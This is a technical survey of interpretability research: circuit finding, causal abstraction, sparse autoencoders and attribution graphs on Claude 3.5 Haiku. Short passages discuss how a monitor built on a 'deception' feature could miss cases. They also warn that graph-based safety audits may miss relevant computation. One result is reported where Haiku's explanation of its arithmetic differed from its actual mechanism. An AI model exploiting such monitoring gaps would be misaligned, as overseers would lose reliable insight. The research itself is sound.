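One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it could check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and output 1 if either is true. A researcher would want to know which algorithm the network uses.

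The researchers ran every possible circuit as a standalone network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways of assigning a logical operation to every neuron that were consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such assignments on average, giving a total of 45,543 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

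Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had just one explanation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but the decrease levelled off at about four functions. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

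Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the options to one. They also doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Their circuit test checked only outputs, so interventions inside the network might still rule out some of the 85 circuits. Language models differ greatly from these toy networks and learn thousands of tasks at once, which may allow fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may be smaller in large models, but think anyone who believes so has to show why.

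On the pragmatic view, having several explanations is acceptable as long as each lets a developer predict and control the behaviour. But it is a problem for someone checking whether a model used a forbidden consideration in reaching a decision, because one of two equally good circuits might include that consideration and the other might not.

### Starting from the algorithm

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out, an approach based on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to something in the network, and changing a variable and its counterpart in matching ways always has matching effects.

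Mueller and colleagues give an example from addition. A person adding 17 and 25 gets 12 from the last digits, writes down 2 and carries the 1. A researcher who thinks that a model does the same proposes a place in its activations where it stores the carried digit, and tests the proposal as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and put that 0 into its calculation of 17 + 25. The algorithm now gives 32 where it should give 42.
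2. Run the model on 30 + 47 and save the activations at the proposed place.
3. Run the model on 17 + 25 with the saved activations in that place.
4. Check whether the model also answers 32.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests on which the model and the algorithm agree. The carried digit is unlikely to be stored in one neuron, so distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in the activations. It trains a rotation of the activation space until swapping values along a few of the new axes has the effect the algorithm predicts.

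Rotations are linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if nonlinear maps are allowed, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under mild assumptions. The main ones are that, at every layer, different inputs always produce different activations and every possible output results from some setting of the activations.

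If the activations still identify the input exactly, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input, calculate the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and after the swap produce activations that lead to the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a version of the Mary and John task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the repeated name came first or second. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched models with random weights on 100% of the tests. It also matched versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

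One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

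Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match largely disappeared. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn a map that works on new inputs from limited data. A match is much better evidence than high accuracy alone if it holds for new names, uses a simple map and disappears when the network's weights are random.

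Restricted maps can also fail, which makes their successes informative. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, DAS found little sign of the carried digit. Its best accuracy was 65% in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Google's Gemma-2 2B, where no method did better than chance. These models may not carry digits as people do, or may store the digit in a form that a rotation can't isolate. DAS did much better on easy multiple-choice science questions, where the hypothesis was that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. At the best layer, DAS matched the position variable on 84% to 88% of tests and the letter on 94% to 99%.

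### The methods compared

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark because researchers had been testing each new method on different tasks with different scores. It covers four models and four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. To avoid depending on one circuit size, they calculate faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measure how far the curve of faithfulness against size is from 1, so 0 is the best score. They also test the methods on a small network with a planted IOI circuit. There, they score a method by the chance that it ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

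| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (steps between inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG (steps between activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
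| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |

The dashes mark tests that would have needed too much time or memory. EAP-IG with steps between inputs did best on average across the benchmark. The faster estimates did better than exact patching of each edge in several cases, partly because exact patching is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Exact patching also measures each edge alone, which may not predict well what happens when many are removed together.

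Circuits for IOI can therefore be found in an eight-billion-parameter model, and by this measure they reproduce its behaviour almost perfectly. However, no method reliably recovered the planted circuit, as the last column shows. The planted network differs from the others, so the columns aren't directly comparable, but a method can clearly score close to 1 on faithfulness and still pick some wrong edges.

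The benchmark's other half tests methods for locating variables such as the carried digit. DAS did best overall, and it was the only method that used the proposed algorithm to learn its directions. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features without using the algorithm, and these features did no better than ordinary neurons.

The benchmark accepts new entries, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on it. The most effective strategies for finding circuits combined several methods and filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. Entries that used non-linear maps to locate variables improved substantially on the earlier results. Sutter and colleagues' proof makes this improvement hard to interpret, because a more flexible map may be either finding the variable in the network or computing it itself. The benchmark partly guards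 against this problem for IOI, because its hidden test set for that task contains names that don't appear in the public data.

### Which findings have held up

The Mary and John circuit has passed more kinds of test than most circuits. Wang and colleagues used it to predict a new error. In Geng and colleagues' test on unseen prompts, it gave the same answer as GPT-2 small 99% of the time. Mueller and colleagues re-examined four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues had proposed that these heads pass on two signals, which name is repeated and where it appears. The new analysis could separate these signals. One head mainly carried the name, and the other three mainly carried its position.

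Geng and colleagues tested how much the exact list of edges matters by replacing edges in the published circuit, which has 963 edges in their version, with random edges from outside it. Replacing one edge made almost no difference. Average agreement with the model fell to 95% when they replaced 5% of the edges, 66% when they replaced 20%, and 48% when they replaced 75%. The circuit as a whole therefore contains something that random edges don't supply, but these results give little reason to think any particular edge is necessary. Joshi and colleagues make the more general point that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the tested prompts and doesn't establish a unique location.

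Other published circuits did less well in the same test. The Greater-Than circuit gave a valid year 99.7% of the time and the acronym circuit agreed with the model on 88% of answers, but the Python documentation circuit agreed on only 34%. Three of the four automated methods did slightly better on that last task, averaging up to 37%, while EAP did worse, at 28%.

The evidence that circuits transfer to new prompts is weaker. The IOI prompts that Geng and colleagues used were new but all followed one sentence template, and Miller and colleagues found that just reversing the order of the first two names changed the circuit's faithfulness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which reviews the wider literature, concludes that circuits often vary with minor experimental choices and fail to generalise. One possible reason is that circuits can fit the original prompts equally well but differ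 in how well they fit new ones.

Mueller and colleagues found good IOI circuits in all four of their models, but they searched each model separately. Their results show that the search methods work beyond GPT-2 small but leave open whether the models share an algorithm. They analyzed the name and position signals only in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads, and invited others to find the corresponding heads in the other three models.

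## Do sparse autoencoders find units the model really uses?

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are coarse, because one head can take part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers get finer units from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. SAEs have produced millions of features, many of which people can interpret, and some features change a model's behaviour when researchers strengthen them. But the dictionary also depends on the SAE's type, size and random starting point, so it isn't simply a list of the model's own parts.

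### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each feature is present in an activation x, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F.

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, w_i and b_i are the encoder's weights and bias for it, d_i is its direction, and c is a constant offset. The F directions, each of length 1, are the dictionary. The standard loss, as Barez and colleagues give it, is the average over many activations of

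‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_F).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), λ is 0.1, and the activation is (3, 4.2). The third feature has encoder weights (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −0.16, so its strength is 1.8 + 3.36 − 0.16 = 5. The table compares using that feature alone with using the other two.

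| Features used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × (1, 0) and 4.2 × (0, 1) | (3, 4.2) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Training favours the single feature, even though its reconstruction is slightly inaccurate. If the model produced this activation by combining two separate concepts, the single feature would be the wrong explanation but would still give the lower loss.

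The penalty also makes feature strengths slightly too small. Newer SAEs avoid this by limiting the number of active features in other ways. TopK keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK applies the same limit on average across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

### How features get their labels

A trained feature is only a list of numbers, and a dictionary may contain millions of them, so researchers have language models write and check the labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used this procedure:

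1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model for a short description, such as "math expressions".
3. Gather 50 passages that activate the feature, some strongly and some weakly, and 50 random passages that do not.
4. Show a second language model the description and the 100 passages, and ask which ones activate the feature. The score is the share it gets right.

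If the second model correctly classifies 42 of the active passages and 46 of the others, the label scores 0.88. Guessing would score about 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, the model judges whether marks on individual words are in the right places. In an older method that takes more compute, the model predicts the feature's strength at each word, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values.

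Like labels for neurons, these labels are only correlational evidence, even when they score well. The test is also fairly easy because the comparison passages are random. The label "legal text" would score well for a feature that responds only to the word "plaintiff", because few random passages are about law.

### Anthropic's evidence from 2023 and 2024

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. Many were interpretable, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who scored features and neurons without knowing which were which found the features much easier to interpret.

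Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left nearly 12 million live features.

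Many of the features were abstract. One responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and nearby tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. They asked another Claude model to rate how well about 1,000 of this feature's activations matched its label, and it rated all the strong ones highly consistent. They had chosen the feature because it was easy to interpret, so this result shows only that some features are clear.

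Templeton and colleagues also found that turning features up, by adding more of their directions to the activations during a run, changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched the features' labels. Unlike a labelling score, this is evidence from an intervention, but it doesn't show that the model uses the feature as a unit. In the example above, adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) also adds some of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it would change the output even if later layers used only those two directions.

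Some of the features concerned deception, power-seeking and dangerous knowledge. The researchers warned against concluding much from this, because a model needs some representation of lying just to understand a story about a liar.

### SAEs on random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the random-weights check to SAEs, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared each trained model with several random versions. One had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the originals, another kept the trained numbers that represent each token and randomised everything else, and a third was the model before training.

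They also ran a control in which each token started as fresh random numbers, so the same word had different numbers each time it appeared. For each version, they trained TopK SAEs on various layers, with 32 active features and 64 times as many dictionary features as the activations had dimensions. They labelled 100 random features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. Reconstruction measures for the trained and random versions were also broadly closer to each other than to those for the control.

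A likely reason is that language is itself made of sparse parts, since any given word is absent from most sentences. If an activation is a sum of a few features, x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = a_1 (Wv_1) + a_2 (Wv_2).

A random layer changes the features' directions, but the same few features are present in the same amounts. An SAE could therefore find readable features in that layer because they were already in the text. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

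The features did differ. In random models they tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs can capture more from a trained model than from a random one, and they cite an earlier test on models of chess games in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in the trained networks. They conclude only that a high average label score doesn't show that an SAE has captured more.

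### SAEs that are partly random themselves

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They used Google's Gemma-2-2B and prevented parts of each SAE from learning. One version kept the dictionary's directions at their random starting values, and another kept the encoder's weights at theirs. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point was at least 0.8. The table gives some of their results.

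| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Label score (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing related ones (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

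The concept test is the least informative, because entirely random directions did as well as trained ones. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck.

The soft-frozen results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they appear, because a direction that stays close to its starting point can still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of size 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its similarity to a real feature could then reach about 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the SAE did clearly worse at reconstruction and at editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

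Their other experiment used artificial data, so they knew the true features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, as in real models. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can thus explain much of the variance by capturing common features and approximating the rest with directions that needn't match the true features.

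When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so an SAE can find the true features under favourable conditions. The other SAE types still recovered almost none, though their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

For real models, researchers can instead train the same SAE twice from different random starting points and compare the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

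By this measure, two SAEs trained on a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Even when nine SAEs for Pythia were compared, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had very good labels. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but a second SAE had no matching feature. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same feature.

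In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, which let them estimate how often each feature reappears. They matched features by direction alone, which is a looser test. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but this depended heavily on the type of SAE.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in at most 5% |
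|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this table, the autoencoder types that reconstruct activations better have fewer stable features. But the trade-off isn't fixed. With more active features, JumpReLU and TopK both explained 90.2% of the variance, but 60% of JumpReLU's features were stable, compared with 50% of TopK's. Longer training increased stability up to a point, after which about 8% of TopK's features remained unstable.

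Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features, then sets of unstable features four times as large, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Labels for unstable features also mentioned a "substring" more often (39%, compared with 11% for stable features). The removal results are some of the better evidence that SAEs find things the model uses, because they link features that keep reappearing to effects on the output.

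Unstable features may also reflect something real that can be described in more than one way, just as the same plane can be described by many pairs of axes. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues created 80 features with independent directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they used for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs similarly covered much the same region of the activation space. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

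Repeating the analysis also helped distinguish a trained model from one with random weights, which label scores can fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, labels could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the dictionary had only 16,384 features, so the features may have matched different tokens in each run.

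The researchers then used stability to build a better dictionary. They pooled the features from several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and trained briefly from that starting point. The resulting dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard tests. The method requires training several SAEs first. Every run in both studies used the same data in the same order, so new data might change the features further.

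### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary's size affects what counts as a feature. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "bank", which may split usefully into "investment bank" and "river bank", or into features that merely detect particular words. The model hasn't changed, so the number of features depends on the researcher's choice of dictionary as well as on the model.

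Absorption is more dangerous for anyone who relies on a feature's label. Suppose one feature represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short". Their directions are perpendicular, and the activation for "short" contains one unit of each. Using both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them, at a strength of √2, reproduces the activation exactly with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors building the letter into the "short" feature and leaving "starts with S" off for that word.

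The general feature then activates on most words beginning with S but fails to activate on a few, for no obvious reason. Researchers can detect this by training a probe for the same concept and looking for words where the probe responds but the feature doesn't. A feature labelled "deception" could have similar gaps, and a high average label score would not reveal them. A monitor that relied on that feature might miss the kinds of deception for which the SAE had learned a more specific feature.

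### Do the standard scores predict usefulness?

Most researchers who propose a new type of SAE show that it reconstructs activations better with the same number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct activations perfectly with one active feature per input and explain nothing. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and tested them in eight ways.

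| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts well with reconstructed activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a label predicts when its feature is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one feature, or a few, can detect a known concept |
| Absorption | How often a general feature fails because a specific one has replaced it |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan and leave its language as French |
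| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the features for one category leaves other categories intact |

Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the other tests. The clearest case was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that the smallest must reconstruct the activations on its own and larger ones add detail. This reduces the training pressure for a specific feature to absorb a general one. With fewer than 100 active features, the Matryoshka SAE came fifth of the seven types at preserving the model's predictions, but it did best on five of the eight measures over the usual range of 40 to 200 active features. Karvonen and colleagues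 report that such hierarchical designs led by 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlations.

Larger dictionaries generally improved label scores and reconstruction. For most SAE types, they also worsened absorption and reduced the benefit of removing a fixed number of features. A developer who chose an SAE by the standard scores could therefore pick one that was worse at isolating a concept.

The practical scores have limits too. Matryoshka's advantage at removing spurious correlations didn't appear in the smaller Pythia model, and simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. Matryoshka's lead on sparse probing and RAVEL is weaker evidence than its lead on absorption, because SAEs that were partly random also did well on those two tests. Matryoshka was also one of the three types that recovered only 7–9% of the known features in the artificial data. A reproducible dictionary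 isn't necessarily useful, since the ReLU type was the most stable across seeds but did worse than the others on five of the eight measures.

### Training the model to be sparse

All these repairs improve the SAE or the tests and leave the model unchanged. Another approach is to train the model so that its activations have a simpler structure. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2025 that fine-tuned language models around a fixed SAE, forcing every activation to be a sparse combination of the SAE's features. The models largely kept their performance.

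In work from 2026, researchers trained the model and the SAE together and also pushed the dictionary's directions towards being perpendicular. The earlier numerical example shows why this helps. The activation (3, 4) is ambiguous when the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), because the third direction overlaps with the other two. Without the third direction, 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) is the only possible description. According to Barez and colleagues, the constraint gave activations a unique description in terms of features that could be reliably recovered, which relabelling an ordinary SAE's features cannot do.

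Requiring perpendicular features gives up much of the extra storage that superposition provides, and a model that must track millions of concepts may need that storage. Other researchers make the weights or the attention sparse, so that each part of the network has fewer connections to follow. In every case the features belong to the modified model, so a developer who retrains a model to make it readable has to deploy the retrained version or show separately that the original works in the same way.

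## How much of an answer does an attribution graph explain?

An SAE shows which features are active on a prompt, but not how they led to the answer. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published circuit tracing, a method that links features into a diagram of the steps behind a single output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The method comes closer than any other to tracing single answers in a commercial model, but the researchers estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

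### A more readable copy of the model

A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output as a sum of a few features, whereas an SAE reconstructs the same activation it takes as input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to study the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small.

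Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ,

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ.

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream, a^ℓ lists the strengths of the features that read from it, ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output, and each W is a set of learned weights. The training loss resembles an SAE's, with the prediction error summed over all layers.

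A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the explanation by letting features write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. The CLT merged these into features at the first layer. The result is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues concede that the CLT's graph leaves out real steps if the original model passes the signal along such a chain.

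The replacement model uses the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP block's output. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so for each prompt the researchers record the gap between each block's real output and the predicted one, and add it back as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence features but are themselves unexplained. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence for the graph.

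### How one feature influences another

Freezing makes everything between two features linear, so the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. The influence of a feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ d_(s,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t.

Here a_s is the strength of s, d_(s,ℓ) is the direction s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction t reads. J_ℓ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a signal from d_(s,ℓ) to e_t. The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer just before t.

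Suppose an "ends in 9" feature has a strength of 2 and writes at two layers, and the signals that reach t from those layers match the direction t reads by 0.3 and 0.5. The feature's influence on t is 2 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 1.6. If an "ends in 6" feature contributes 1.5, an error node 0.4 and all other features −0.2, the total input to t is 3.3. JumpReLU outputs 3.3 if that exceeds t's threshold, and zero otherwise.

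An attribution graph has a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature, each error and each likely output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute size of every connection, rescale these so that the connections into each node add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The total influence of one node on another, along paths of any length, is then

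B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Pruning a graph to the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output typically leaves one node in ten and one connection in 500, but hundreds of nodes may still remain. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58.

People then label the features and sort them into groups called supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for that prompt, so the researchers treated the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. They didn't measure whether their groupings were sensible and left readers to judge.

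### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's answer to "36+59=" is one of the clearest published cases. Its graph has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 leading to a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, and then to features for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

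The lookup step is there because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold, its input h is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, plus a constant. It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4).

If the feature responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive (taking the threshold as zero), so at least one term on the right must also be positive. The feature would then also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

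To check the graph, the researchers set groups of features in Haiku to the negative of their original values. Reversing the "ends in 6" group weakened the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Reversing the approximate-size features weakened the size path and left the last-digit path alone. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. The answer 98 is consistent with adding 9 + 9, which ends in 8, but reversing the "ends in 9" group gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92. The experiments therefore support the split into two paths better than they support any precise account of the arithmetic.

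The same lookup feature was active when Haiku completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the model had to add 36 to 59 to get the year. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment because the year changed as the feature's label predicts, in text that doesn't look like arithmetic.

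Some of these checks were almost certain to pass. The interventions fix MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, so before that layer one feature's direct effect on another has to match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. But the graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

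We can be less sure that lookup tables are the best description of what the model does. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry. In a joint post of August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with others from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, noted that attribution graphs don't seem to recover this structure. Transcoders are trained to preserve information rather than geometry, and may "shatter" a helix into many separate features. They also call each graph an execution trace, since it shows how a model computed one sum but not how it adds in general. Ameisen and colleagues got a more general picture by plotting how features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They consider their features broadly consistent with the trigonometric account.

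### How much is missing

The table gives the researchers' own figures for their largest CLTs. They reported the last two figures for one model each.

| Measure | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Error in predicting MLP outputs | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Replacement model picks the same next token | 50% | – |
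| Prompts that gave satisfying insight | – | About 25% |

The 50% figure is for the replacement model without error nodes. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from the paper's own memory tasks. So agreement rates depend heavily on the prompts, as well as on the transcoder.

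Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure the role of error nodes. Suppose an output gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from an error node, while that feature gets 70% of its input from the prompt and 30% from another error node. Only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.42. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's importance. In this example, it is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7) ÷ 1.6 = 0.64.

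For one real prompt about contacting patent examiners by telephone, the graph scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. About 39% of the influence on the answer therefore started at error nodes. A graph built with per-layer transcoders scored almost the same on completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement.

Error nodes sometimes hide everything of interest. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled words, for malware that searches for passwords. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal.

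The explained part of a graph can be wrong too, because the CLT may produce the right activations through different steps from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made matching changes to the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph have less support than short ones.

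Lindsey and colleagues say that their published cases are a biased sample of successes, and that even in these cases attribution graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They also warn that a safety audit using these graphs would quite likely miss the computation that mattered.

### What frozen attention leaves out

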